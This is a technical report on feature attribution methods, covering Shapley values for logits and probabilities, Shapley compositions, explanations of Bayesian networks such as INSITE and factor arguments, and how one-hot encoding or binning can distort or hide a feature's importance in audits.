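A neural network that distinguishes several classes usually calculates a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_A = exp(z_A) / [ exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) ]

An attribution can divide a logit, a probability, the difference between two logits, or the log odds of one set of classes against another. The three-disease example shows how these differ. All three of the network's logits start at zero, and each positive result adds log 0.6 = −0.51 to the logit of A, −0.11 to B's and −2.30 to C's. This network gives the same probabilities as Bayes' theorem. The table shows the Shapley value of each of two positive results, with no results as the baseline.

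| Output explained | Score of each result |
|---|---|
| Logit of A | −0.51 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | −0.41 |
| Logit of A minus logit of C | +1.79 |
| Log odds of A against "B or C" | −0.07 |
| Probability of A | −1.4 percentage points |

The logit is a common choice. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), for instance, explains image classifiers by calculating how much each part of an image contributes to the logit of one chosen class, and notes that the same part can contribute differently to other classes. But a logit has no meaning by itself, because adding the same number to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged. If each positive result added an extra 2.30 to all three logits, the network would make the same predictions, but the result's score for the logit of A would change from −0.51 to +1.79. The other four scores in the table would stay the same.

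Logits and probabilities can also disagree about a feature's direction. *ECSEL* (2026), which describes a classifier built from readable equations, derives the rule for small changes. If g_A, g_B and g_C are the rates at which a feature raises the three logits, the probability of A changes at the rate

p_A × [ g_A − (p_A g_A + p_B g_B + p_C g_C) ]

A feature therefore raises the probability of A only if it raises the logit of A by more than the average increase across all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose A has a probability of 40%, the other two classes have probabilities of 50% and 10%, and a feature changes the three logits at rates of 1, 2 and 0, respectively. The weighted average is 1.4, which is more than A's rate of 1, so the probability of A falls even though its logit rises. Other features can change the sign of this effect by changing the current probabilities,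 just as the first test result changed the effect of the second.

The choice of output also determines whether merging features changes their scores. In this network, each test result adds a fixed amount to each logit, so the difference between two logits contains no interactions, and the score of a merged group is the sum of its members' separate scores. The probability of A contains interactions. Three positive results lower this probability by 10.5 points, and each result has a Shapley value of −3.5. Merging two of the results changes their combined score from −7.0 to −8.7 and halves the third result's score to −1.8.

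Merging classes has the opposite effect. As in the earlier flu example, scores for separate probabilities add up when classes merge. Logits don't combine in this way, because the log odds of A against "B or C" are

z_A − log [ exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) ]

Taking the logarithm of a sum creates interactions between features even if the logits have none. In this example, probabilities allow classes to be merged without changing the total, and differences between logits allow features to be merged, but neither allows both.

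For most readers, the difference between two logits is the clearest choice, provided the explanation names both classes. This difference equals the log odds between the classes, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary constant. By the linearity that *Shapley in Context* uses, its attributions are one class's attributions minus the other's. If the question is about a superclass, such as whether an animal is any kind of dog, it is better to add up the breeds' probabilities first and explain the total or its log odds, because averaging the breeds' logits would answer a different question.

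### One attribution for all the classes

Explaining each class separately can produce scores that imply probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose the three-disease network has two positive results, and we calculate Shapley values for the log odds of each disease against the other two. Adding both results' scores to the starting log odds gives the correct final probabilities. Adding only the first result's scores gives 32% for A, 51% for B and 6% for C, a total of 89%.

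*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by treating the list of class probabilities as a single object. It combines two lists by multiplying them class by class and rescaling the result to sum to 1, which is how Bayes' theorem combines prior probabilities with likelihoods. Calculating Shapley values with this operation instead of addition gives each feature its own list, called a Shapley composition. Combining the features' lists with the baseline list gives the model's prediction, and every intermediate step is a valid set of probabilities.

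Noé and colleagues prove that this is the only method that satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency under their version of addition. In the three-disease example, each positive result has the composition (0.375, 0.5625, 0.0625), which is (0.6, 0.9, 0.1) rescaled. Combining two of them gives the correct probabilities of 30.5%, 68.6% and 0.8%. The composition also contains both pairwise comparisons, since 0.375 is two thirds of 0.5625 and six times 0.0625.

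*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* proves that if an attribution satisfies Shapley's axioms for all of a model's outputs together, it must equal the ordinary Shapley values calculated separately for each output. A method that moves credit between outputs therefore has to give up one of the axioms. The theorem uses ordinary addition, so it doesn't rule out Shapley compositions, which fit the same result once the probabilities are converted to log ratios. Each log ratio then gets its own ordinary Shapley values, and the lists of probabilities are another way of writing those values.

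With three classes, the compositions can be drawn as arrows on a flat map divided into regions according to which class is most likely. Noé and colleagues did this for a classifier that identifies three species of iris. For a *versicolor* flower, the arrows for petal width (1.27) and petal length (1.02) were longer than those for the two sepal measurements (0.36 and 0.28). The arrow for petal length was almost at right angles to the direction of *virginica*, so petal length mainly helped the classifier distinguish *versicolor* from the third species, *setosa*. A single importance score would not have shown this.

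A map of four classes needs three dimensions, and no map can show more than four classes in full. For a classifier of the ten digits, Noé and colleagues therefore mapped only two comparisons: 0 against 6, and 1 against the pair 7 and 8. They also drew bar charts and line graphs, which show all ten classes in one plot. Their examples are small demonstrations, and their method for estimating the compositions assumes that the features are independent. Like ordinary Shapley values, compositions take longer to compute as the number of features grows.

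The comparisons between groups of classes use the geometric mean of the probabilities in each group, which for two classes is the square root of their product. For A against B and C, each positive result gives a ratio of 0.6/√(0.9 × 0.1) = 2, however common the diseases are, and two positive results give a ratio of 4. Those two results lower the probability of A from 33.3% to 30.5%, even though a ratio of 4 looks like strong evidence for A. The geometric mean for B and C is low because C has become very unlikely, but B is now more than twice as likely as A.

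Splitting a class also changes such a comparison. Suppose doctors divide C into two equally common subtypes, and 10% of patients with either subtype test positive. The geometric mean of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 is 0.21, so the ratio for A against all the other classes rises from 2 to 2.9. The ordinary ratio for A against "not A" stays at 1.2, because the patients and their test results have not changed.

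## How do explanations of Bayesian networks handle evidence that interacts?

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables whose arrows show direct dependence. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it, and multiplying the tables gives the probability of every combination of values. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, describe a general way to calculate exact probabilities in individual cases. Unlike most classifiers, a Bayesian network needs no extra assumptions when only some features are known, so we can compare an explanation with the exact answer.

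Researchers often use a small network of lung diseases called ASIA for demonstrations. In it, smoking makes lung cancer and bronchitis more likely, and a trip to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely. Cancer and tuberculosis can each cause an abnormal X-ray, and all three diseases can cause shortness of breath. The network's usual tables give these probabilities of lung cancer:

| Findings | Probability of lung cancer |
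|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Tuberculosis present | 5.5% |
| Abnormal X-ray | 48.9% |
| Abnormal X-ray, tuberculosis present | 5.5% |
| Abnormal X-ray, tuberculosis absent | 53.3% |

Learning that a patient has tuberculosis does not by itself change the probability of cancer. An abnormal X-ray raises that probability, but learning that the patient also has tuberculosis returns it to its original value, because tuberculosis fully accounts for the X-ray. Statisticians call this pattern explaining away.

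### Balance sheets

One early way to explain a diagnosis was a table of the findings for and against it. *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) mentions a system that Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones built in 1984 to diagnose indigestion. Its table, called an "evidence balance sheet", listed each finding's weight of evidence. These weights can be added together if the findings meet the naive Bayes assumption.

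Madigan, Mosurski and Almond later adapted the balance sheet to Bayesian networks by calculating each finding's weight given the findings already entered. The entries then always add up to the right total, but Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A Review of Explanation Methods for Bayesian Networks*, point out that a finding's importance depends on the order in which the user enters the evidence. For a patient with an abnormal X-ray and tuberculosis, the two possible balance sheets for lung cancer, in decibans, are:

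| Order | X-ray | Tuberculosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray first | +12.2 | −12.2 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One sheet shows two strong findings that cancel out, and the other shows two irrelevant findings. Averaging over the two orders in which the findings can be added gives the Shapley values, +6.1 and −6.1. The network's probabilities are all known here, so the disagreement comes entirely from how the joint effect is divided between the findings.

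### Leaving findings out

INSITE, which Henri Suermondt developed in the early 1990s, measures a finding's influence by leaving it out and recalculating the probabilities. It measures the change with relative entropy. For a variable D with values dᵢ and evidence e, the total effect of the evidence is

Σ over i of P(dᵢ | e) × log [ P(dᵢ | e) / P(dᵢ) ]

INSITE measures the effect of omitting one finding by replacing P(dᵢ) with the probability given all the other findings. The result no longer depends on order, but it can still mislead when findings interact. For the patient with tuberculosis and an abnormal X-ray, leaving out tuberculosis raises the probability of cancer to 48.9%, while leaving out the X-ray does not change it. Tuberculosis therefore appears important and the X-ray irrelevant, although tuberculosis affects the probability of cancer only because of the abnormal X-ray.

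Omitting one finding at a time can produce two other mistakes, as the duplicate symptoms and paired blood markers from the previous section show. "Fever" and "high temperature" both seem irrelevant, because leaving out either one changes nothing. Leaving out either blood marker removes their whole joint effect, so each seems responsible for all of it.

INSITE can avoid these mistakes by leaving out sets of findings as well as single ones. But the number of sets doubles with every extra finding, so INSITE tests findings one at a time when a full search would take too long. It then checks whether the findings that seemed unimportant individually matter when all of them are left out together, which catches findings that duplicate each other.

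INSITE also highlights the chains of variables through which evidence reaches the conclusion, and marks those that conflict with the overall result. BANTER, a teaching program based on INSITE, scores a chain by the smallest change in probability at any variable along it. If the effects of two findings on any of these variables cancel out, the chain's score is zero, even though both findings may be informative.

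Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE with six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students. Each person assessed ten surgical cases, first without help and then with ALARM, a network of 37 variables for monitoring patients during surgery. INSITE's explanations were available for half the cases, giving 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without. People added wrong diagnoses in one assessment with explanations and in seven without. They became more confident in 31 assessments with explanations and in 19 without.

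The researchers chose only cases in which ALARM's leading diagnosis was correct, so following it could only help. The study therefore doesn't show whether the explanations would help people notice a wrong conclusion, and it didn't test whether people understood how findings interact.

### Keeping interacting findings together

Other methods describe an interaction in words or show it as a single step. Druzdzel and Henrion replaced the network's numbers with signs for positive and negative influence, and wrote a separate sentence pattern for explaining away. Lacave and Díez give the pattern: A and B may each cause C, and because A explains C, there is no evidence for B. This conclusion is right for tuberculosis and the X-ray, but too strong when A only partly accounts for C. Signs also can't determine the net effect of a positive and a negative influence, because it depends on the sizes of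 both.

Timmer and colleagues introduced support graphs, which link all the evidence to the conclusion through a series of inference steps. Findings that interact can be premises of the same step. For example, "lung disease" and "no tuberculosis" together support "lung cancer". This avoids dividing credit between them arbitrarily, much as merging two interacting features does. Sevilla objects in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) that a support graph doesn't separate the effects of a step's premises, so a reader can't tell which of them matters most.

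Incremental explanation, a method designed for doctors, first gives a short summary that sorts the important findings into those that support the change in probability and those that don't. On request, according to *Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, it also describes how the evidence affects some of the intermediate unobserved variables.

An explanation that includes only the important findings can hide a conflict between findings. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, show an incremental explanation for a patient with an abnormal X-ray and no shortness of breath. These findings together raise the probability that the patient does not have bronchitis from 55.0% to 80.7%. The explanation lists the absence of shortness of breath as the only significant finding. Exact inference from that finding alone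 gives 84.7%, so the X-ray lowers the probability by 4 points. Omitting the X-ray shortens the explanation but makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is.

### Factor arguments

Sevilla's method scores the routes that evidence takes through a network instead of the findings themselves. Each route, called a factor argument, is a part of the network that leads from one or more observations to the target variable, and its rules are the network's probability tables. SHAP might show that bronchitis makes shortness of breath more likely, but not how much of the effect is direct and how much comes from bronchitis being a sign of smoking, and therefore of possible cancer.

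Each step passes on an effect, which is a list of numbers showing how strongly the evidence favours each value of a variable. An observation has an effect of 1 on the observed value and 0 on the others. For a table φ and premises with effects δ₁ to δₙ, the effect on the next variable, Y, is

effect on Y = [ Σ φ × δ₁ × … × δₙ ] / [ Σ φ ]

Both sums run over all the variables in the table except Y. Dividing by the second sum removes what the table would imply without the premises. If several steps in an argument lead to the same variable, their effects are multiplied together.

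In ASIA, an X-ray is abnormal for 98% of patients who have cancer or tuberculosis and for 5% of other patients. An abnormal X-ray therefore favours "cancer or tuberculosis" by 0.98 to 0.05. If the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, the same ratio applies to cancer alone. The strength of an argument for an outcome t is

strength = log [ effect on t / average effect on the other outcomes ]

The strength here is ln(0.98/0.05) = 2.98. Multiplying the prior odds of cancer by 0.98/0.05 gives the correct probability, 53.3%.

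The formula does much worse if nobody has tested for tuberculosis. It then favours cancer by only 1.9 to 1 and gives a probability of 10%, while the exact answer is 48.9%. The error arises because the table linking the two diseases to "cancer or tuberculosis" doesn't include how common tuberculosis is, so the formula adds up the rows for tuberculosis "present" and "absent" as if they were equally likely. Only about 1% of patients have tuberculosis. This comparison is a new calculation from Sevilla's definition, which Sevilla and colleagues call purely heuristic.

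This error affects the sentences the method generates. To describe explaining away, one version first states what usually follows from a finding and then how another finding changes that conclusion. In the ASIA network, it states that since tuberculosis is absent, we can be "strongly more certain" of lung cancer. But ruling out tuberculosis raises the probability of cancer only from 48.9% to 53.3%, because tuberculosis was already unlikely.

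### When should two arguments appear separately?

Sevilla calls two arguments independent if their combined effect is the product of their individual effects. Independent arguments can appear separately in an explanation, but dependent ones have to appear together.

Suppose an effect C occurs only if two independent causes, A and B, are both present, and each is present half the time. Observing either cause alone triples the odds of C. Observing both makes C certain, but multiplying their separate effects would raise its probability only from 25% to 75%. An explanation that presented A and B as separate arguments for C would hide the fact that C needs both.

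Exact independence is rare, so the method allows a small difference between the arguments' combined effect and the product of their separate effects. It divides the combined effect by this product and calculates the strength of the result for each outcome. If the largest absolute strength is below a threshold, the arguments can appear separately.

In Sevilla's example from the ASIA network, two arguments lead from bronchitis to shortness of breath. One follows the direct link, and the other goes through smoking, lung cancer and "cancer or tuberculosis". The direct argument favours shortness of breath by 3.40 to 1 under the step formula, and the indirect one by 1.07 to 1. The product of these ratios is 3.64, and the effect of the two arguments combined is 3.52. The logarithms of 3.64 and 3.52 differ by about 0.03, and Sevilla counts the arguments as approximately independent at a threshold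 of 0.03.

However, exact inference gives a ratio of 5.4. Bronchitis raises the probability of shortness of breath from 43.6% to 80.8%, while both versions of the explanation imply about 73% or 74%. The threshold test compares two results of the same approximate formula, so passing it shows only that splitting the argument adds little further error.

The threshold also affects the grouping. Sevilla uses 0.5 in other examples, which allows the product to differ from the combined effect by a factor of up to 1.65 when there are two outcomes. Lowering the threshold produces fewer, more complicated arguments from the same network and evidence, so an explanation should state the threshold.

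To find the arguments, the program lists every path from an observation to the target and tests combinations of paths. It keeps the combinations that it can't split and sorts them by strength. The number of combinations grows very quickly, so for larger networks the program limits the length of the paths and the number it combines.

Sevilla tested the method on 200 random questions for each of two networks, multiplying the prior odds by the effects of all the arguments. The table compares the method's errors, in percentage points, with those from using the prior probability alone.

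| Network | Method | Average error | Error exceeded in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | Factor arguments | 7.8 | 27.8 |
| ASIA | Prior probability | 17.2 | 87.0 |
| ALARM | Factor arguments | 8.6 | 37.3 |
| ALARM | Prior probability | 22.4 | 81.8 |

Using the arguments prevents many of the largest errors but helps less in typical cases. On ASIA, the median error was 5.0 points with the arguments and 5.5 without them. On ALARM, the median error in log odds was about the same with or without them.

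Sevilla and colleagues later tested the method on seven networks with up to 37 variables and found average errors of 7 to 14 points in the estimated probabilities. The method ranked the probabilities much better, with correlations of at least 0.92 between its rankings and those from message passing, a standard inference algorithm. It also tended to overstate the effects of the evidence. These results support using factor arguments to judge which way the evidence points, but not to estimate probabilities.

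### The strength depends on the list of outcomes

The strength formula compares one outcome with the average of the others, so splitting an outcome in two can change the strength. For example, a single test result might have effects of 6, 9 and 1 on diseases A, B and C, the same proportions as in the three-disease example. The effects on B and C average 5, so the strength for A is log(6/5), which is positive, and the result counts in favour of A.

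If the network lists B as two subtypes that the test doesn't distinguish, the effects become 6, 9, 9 and 1. The three effects other than A's now average 19/3, or about 6.33. The strength for A becomes log(6/6.33), which is negative, so the same result counts against A. Splitting C instead gives log(6/3.67) and makes the result look like stronger evidence for A. These calculations are original to this report and apply the published formula.

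Sevilla justifies the average by saying that the strength is the weight of evidence for someone who initially considers all the outcomes equally likely. But those initial probabilities depend on how the outcomes are listed. B starts with a probability of one third when three diseases are listed, and one half when its two subtypes are listed separately. The actual probability of each disease doesn't depend on the list, so in the three-disease example one positive result raises the probability of A with either list.

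Splitting an outcome can also change which arguments appear together, because the threshold test uses the same average. Suppose two arguments have a combined effect on A that is 50% larger than the product of their separate effects, with no difference for B or C. The largest difference in strength is log 1.5 = 0.41. Splitting A into two subtypes with the same effects lowers this difference to 0.29. At a threshold of 0.3, the program would show one joint argument for the original list of outcomes and two separate arguments for the longer list.

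If there are only two outcomes, no averaging is needed and the strength is an ordinary log ratio. An explanation can avoid the problem with more outcomes by comparing two specific ones, because their ratio doesn't depend on how many subtypes the network lists.

### Do people understand the explanations?

Sevilla and colleagues compared factor arguments with incremental explanation and a baseline that reported only the change in probability. They recruited 25 people from their professional network in computer science and engineering, only two of whom were experienced users of Bayesian networks. They excluded four who misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Each participant saw two of three ASIA scenarios, one of which involved competing causes of the same finding. All the explanations included pictures of the network.

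| Measure | Baseline | Factor arguments | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.83 | 2.93 |
| Helped me understand (1 to 5) | 3.24 | 4.10 | 3.15 |
| Votes for best explanation | 9 | 27 | 5 |

The advantage in understanding was statistically significant against both alternatives, but factor arguments were not significantly easier to follow than the baseline. Some participants found them too detailed. Others didn't see why the incremental explanation left out some of the evidence.

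The ratings measure whether people felt they understood, not whether they could predict how one finding would change the effect of another. An explanation that overstated the importance of ruling out tuberculosis could still be rated highly. Participants also voted more than once, so the 41 votes are not independent, although the significance test assumes they are. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the network was small and that the participants weren't doctors.

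*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025) tested how well participants could answer questions about a network's reasoning, including how one observation influences the impact of others. They did better with verbal, visual or combined explanations than with an ordinary interface. For some types of question, combined explanations worked better than either kind alone.

### Explaining a likelihood ratio in words

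Forensic scientists use Bayesian networks to calculate likelihood ratios for a suspect's guilt against innocence. In *An Exploratory Study of Hybrid Explanation of Bayesian Network Derived Likelihood Ratios*, Keppens (2026) asked the language model GPT-5.4 to explain such ratios. One network describes a violent crime in which traces can pass between suspect and victim in either direction.

A trace on the victim that matches the suspect has a likelihood ratio of 390 by itself. If investigators have already found a trace on the suspect that matches the victim, the ratio falls to 18. The earlier trace makes contact between the two people more likely even if the suspect is innocent, so the new trace is less surprising. Multiplying the separate ratios for the two traces would overstate their joint ratio by a factor of about 22.

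When GPT-5.4 calculated the ratio itself, nearly half of 100 attempts gave about 390 instead of 18. In a typical wrong answer, it described the ratio as taking the earlier trace into account, then argued incorrectly that that trace made no difference. This mistake is serious for evidence in court because a fluent explanation supports the wrong number.

Supplying the exact ratio and the probabilities of the network's variables under each hypothesis removed the errors in repeated tests. But these numbers alone didn't always lead to a good explanation. In another network, a juror learns after an acquittal that the defendant had committed earlier offences. This evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.66, so it slightly favours innocence.

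The reason is again explaining away. If the defendant is guilty, hard evidence probably explains the charge. If the defendant is innocent, hard evidence is less likely to exist, and a criminal record becomes a better explanation for the charge. GPT-5.4 often described this mechanism when Keppens supplied both the probabilities and the messages that an approximate inference algorithm passes between variables. When given only the probabilities, it typically reported that the verdict had changed them, and described the mechanism only after a follow-up question.

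Keppens studied four small networks and judged the explanations qualitatively, so we don't know how often they would be complete. But the method has a practical advantage over asking a language model to do everything, because the exact program calculates how the findings interact and the language model only has to describe the result.

### The most probable explanation

Some methods look for the hidden facts that best account for all the findings, instead of dividing credit among them. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2011) include two such methods among the principled approaches to explanation in Bayesian networks. The most probable explanation (MPE) is the most probable combination of values for all the unobserved variables. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) assignment is the most probable combination for a chosen subset of them.

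Both use exact joint probabilities, so they account for every interaction in the evidence. However, the top-ranked explanation can change when someone splits a value or adds a variable. In the three-disease example, B is the most probable disease after one positive test, at 56.3%. Suppose the network also includes a secondary infection that affects half of patients with B and nobody else.

| Combination | Probability |
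|---|---|
| A, no infection | 37.5% |
| B, infection | 28.1% |
| B, no infection | 28.1% |
| C, no infection | 6.3% |

The MPE now includes A, although the patient is still more likely to have B. The MAP assignment for the disease alone is B, because the two rows for B are added together before the most probable disease is selected. Splitting B into two equally common subtypes would have the same effect as adding the infection, and merging the subtypes would put B back in the MPE.

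A program that finds the most probable full combination and then displays only the disease would still show A. Lacave and Díez review several ways to shorten these explanations, such as leaving out variables that have their usual values or are nearly irrelevant to the evidence. The choice between A and B, however, depends on whether the program sums over the infection before it picks a disease.

The right level of detail depends on what the user has to decide. If every patient with B needs the same treatment, the two rows should be combined, and B is the better guess. If B with the infection needs a different treatment from B without it, A is the most probable single case, though its probability is still below one half. Listing the three most probable combinations would show that two of them involve B.

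The most probable explanation (MPE) can also have a low probability even when each variable's most likely value has a high probability. If 20 unobserved variables are independent and each has a 90% chance of taking its most likely value, the chance that all of them do is only 12%. The MPE is still that combination, so a reader needs to see its probability as well.

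## What happens when a feature's values are binned or encoded differently?

Splitting an input feature can change its Shapley value, much as splitting a disease into subtypes can change the most probable explanation in a Bayesian network. Software often makes the split automatically. Most models need numbers, so engineers turn a categorical feature, such as a person's occupation, into several yes/no columns before training. One-hot encoding makes one column for each category. Dummy encoding omits the column for one category, which applies when all the remaining columns are "no". Both encodings carry the same information as the original feature, but they give the Shapley calculation more players.

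When occupation is encoded as fifteen columns, one for each occupation, readers still want a single score for it. The usual practice is to add up the columns' Shapley values. Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020) did this in *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* for methods that couldn't handle categories directly, and Hwang and colleagues did it for race. In general, the sum does not equal the Shapley value of the original feature.

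### Why adding up the columns fails

Suppose a shop sells bread, ice cream and soup, and a model predicts how far sales will differ from normal. For each degree above the average temperature, the model adds 4 sales for bread and 28 for ice cream, and subtracts 40 for soup. At every temperature, half the rows in the data are for ice cream, a quarter for bread and a quarter for soup. On a day one degree warmer than average, the model predicts 4 extra sales of bread, against a baseline of 0.

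If "product" is a single feature, there are only two orders in which to learn the features. Someone who learns the temperature first expects 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 28 − 0.25 × 40 = 5 extra sales, and learning that the product is bread then lowers this to 4. Someone who learns the product first still expects 0, and learning the temperature then adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives the temperature a score of 4.5 and the product a score of −0.5.

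When each product has its own column, learning one column's value may only partly reveal the product. On this warm day, learning "ice cream: no" leaves bread and soup equally likely, with an expected result of −18. Learning "soup: no" leaves bread and ice cream, with an expected result of +20. The table gives the Shapley values under the conditional version of v, with the columns' scores added up.

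| Encoding of the product | Temperature | Product |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 4.50 | −0.50 |
| One-hot, three columns | 3.75 | +0.25 |
| Dummy, bread left out | 3.33 | +0.67 |
| Dummy, ice cream left out | 7.00 | −3.00 |
| Dummy, soup left out | 0.67 | +3.33 |

The model, the day and the prediction are the same in every row, and the scores in each row add up to 4. But the product's score changes sign depending on which category is left out, and that choice is usually arbitrary. Leaving out soup makes the product look five times as important as the temperature.

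Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, found the same problem in a model where a three-way category sets the coefficients of three numerical features. In one case they plotted, the category's summed score had different signs under one-hot and dummy encoding. The sums had large errors in almost all of 1,000 new cases, and dummy encoding did much worse than one-hot. The numerical features' scores were also wrong, like the temperature's score in the shop example.

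Their remedy is to treat all of a feature's columns as one player. The columns are then either all known or all unknown, so no product is partly known and the calculation matches the one for the original feature. In the shop example, this gives 4.5 and −0.5 for every encoding. This is the grouped Shapley value again, but the case for grouping is stronger here than for a group such as "finances", because the bread and soup columns came from one feature, while income and debt were always separate and people can reasonably disagree about whether to merge them.

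Amoukou and colleagues prove this for the conditional version. In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) prove a matching result for the marginal version, with any number of categorical features. They call adding up the columns' Shapley values a "common misconception". They instead use the Owen value, with each feature's columns as a group, so that the columns' scores add up to the original feature's Shapley value.

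The marginal version also has a problem when the columns are separate. It fills in unknown columns from other rows of the data, so it can create a product that is both bread and soup, or no product at all. The model's output for such a row is meaningless but still affects the columns' scores. Even the Owen values of single columns depend on these impossible rows, but their total doesn't, because it uses only cases where all the columns come from the same row.

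### How often does the sum mislead?

As with other groups, adding up the columns' scores is safe if the features are independent and the model only adds up their effects. Redelmeier and colleagues' simulations, which used models that add up the effects of several categorical features, fit this. They measured each method's average error against the exact conditional Shapley values. For three features with three categories each, the error was almost the same with and without one-hot columns when the features were independent (0.0278 and 0.0274). At a correlation of 0.8, it was 0.0431 with the columns and 0.0244 without them. Not all of this difference comes from adding up the scores, because the two methods also had to estimate different probabilities. With four features and a correlation of 0.1, the version with one-hot columns was more accurate, with an error of 0.0305 against 0.0414.

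Handling the categories directly was also 8 to 79 times faster, since three features with four categories become nine columns even under dummy encoding.

The best figure for real data comes from *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021). The researchers trained a random forest on UCI Adult, a US census data set, using only marital status, type of employer, race and education. Merging each feature's encoded columns, instead of adding up their separate scores, changed the ranking of the four features for 10% of 5,000 people. For one married local-government worker who had left school by the fourth grade, education was important by the summed score but not by the merged one. The 10% is rough because it relies on TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree-based models that the same researchers found inaccurate when features depend on each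 other.

### Binning with and without retraining

Changing a feature's units causes none of these problems. Amoukou and colleagues prove that the Shapley value stays the same under any smooth, reversible change to a single feature, such as giving age in months instead of years, provided the model is rewritten to match. Binning is different because it can't be reversed, so no rewritten model can distinguish a 30-year-old from a 49-year-old by age once both are recorded as "under 50".

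Hwang and colleagues tested binning on two data sets from the American Community Survey, both for Virginia in 2018. They used one, with about 46,000 people, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the other, with about 25,500, to predict whether a person has public health insurance. They divided age into bins of equal width or bins with equal numbers of people, and used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

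In some experiments, age was binned before training, so each set of bins produced a new model. Age generally became more important as the number of bins rose. Among people for whom age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places, and for some people its rank changed by as many as 20. These shifts may be accurate, because a model that receives only a few broad age bands has less to learn from age, and its explanations should reflect that.

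Merging race categories had a less uniform effect. When Hwang and colleagues retrained the income model with only "Asian" and "everyone else", race's average score fell, and race was the top feature for far fewer people. But for those people, its average score was higher than before, which an average over the whole population would not show.

Their other experiments kept the model fixed. They trained it on exact ages and binned only the ages used for the explanation. One sentence in their formal description implies that they retrained the model here too, but this conflicts with their account of the set-up. For one person in the income data, dividing age into 12 equal-width bins moved age from first to fifth place among the features. The paper gives two different values for this person's original age score, 0.99 and −0.59, so it is safer to rely on the ranks.

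This second kind of experiment is more worrying for an auditor because the model that decides on applicants still uses their exact ages, while age appears less important in the explanation.

### Choosing bins to hide a feature

A company could look for bins that make age seem unimportant. Hwang and colleagues automated the search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Over 300 trials, the optimiser moved the bin edges between ages 17 and 94 to push age as far down the feature ranking as possible.

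The search was constrained only to keep fidelity, the share of people whose scores still add up to the model's original decision, at least as high as with equal-width bins. It mostly pushed age further down than equal-width bins did. On the income data, fidelity was 94.6% with seven bins but 88.6% with two, so with two bins more than one explanation in ten pointed to the wrong decision. An auditor could look for such mismatches only with access to the original decisions. In the scenario Hwang and colleagues describe, the auditor receives the prepared data and can query the model.

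Race's importance was even easier to hide. Putting White and Black people in one category in the insurance data brought it close to zero, and 98% of the explanations still matched the original decisions. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal for the model and that merging the categories weakens that signal.

Part of the fall may occur because merging categories reduces the number of columns for race. The score for race is the sum of its columns' scores, and the shop example shows that changing the number of columns can by itself change the sum. The result also depends on how the merged category enters a model that was trained with separate columns for White and Black people. Repeating the test with race's columns treated as one player would remove the uncertainty about the number of columns, but not the uncertainty about how the merged category enters the model.

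### A different person against a different background

Patel argues that when the model is fixed and only the ages are binned, it makes no difference whether the ages are binned before or after KernelSHAP builds its test rows. KernelSHAP, a standard method for estimating marginal Shapley values, builds each row by taking some features from the person being explained and the rest from someone in a background sample. The age in each row therefore comes from one of these two people, and its bin is the same whenever the binning is done.

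Write q for the step that replaces an exact age with the midpoint of its bin, and f∘q for the model with this step in front of it. For a person x and a background sample B,

KernelSHAP(f∘q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

The right side is an ordinary explanation of a person with a different age, compared with a population whose ages have also changed. The left side is the same explanation, although it looks like a new way of explaining the original person. Patel calculated both sides for 12 people and found no difference.

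Binning can change a person's age by many years. With three equal-width bins, Patel's method treated everyone younger than about 41.3 as 29.2 years old, and the midpoint of the next bin is about 53.5. Suppose a model adds one point for each year of age, and the average age is 39 both before and after binning. Binning then lowers a 41-year-old's age score from +2 to −9.8 and raises a 42-year-old's from +3 to +14.5. Both scores are correct for the binned ages that the model received, but not for the people's actual ages.

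The proof holds for any Shapley calculation that fills in missing features from a background sample. If Hwang and colleagues calculated their fixed-model scores this way, the scores show that someone can replace the applicant's age with a different one and present the result as an explanation of the original decision, which is a serious weakness in an audit. The scores don't show that one model and one applicant can have two valid explanations.

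### Is the change larger than the noise?

KernelSHAP usually tests only a sample of the possible combinations of features, so running it twice on the same person gives slightly different scores. Patel measured this variation and counted an effect of binning as real only if it exceeded this noise floor. The frozen model was a random forest trained on UCI Adult, and Patel explained its predictions for 120 people.

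It also tested LIME, which makes many random changes to a person's features, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear formula to them, whose coefficients are the explanation. LIME normally bins numerical features itself, so Patel turned that setting off. In the table, a ratio above 1 means binning changed the age score by more than a re-run typically did.

| Bins for age | Median change in SHAP score (percentage points) | SHAP change ÷ noise | LIME change ÷ noise | Changed decisions |
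|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal-width | 2.15 | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5 equal-width | 0.33 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10 equal-width | 0.12 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 3 equal-count | 0.62 | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5 equal-count | 0.36 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10 equal-count | 0.09 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

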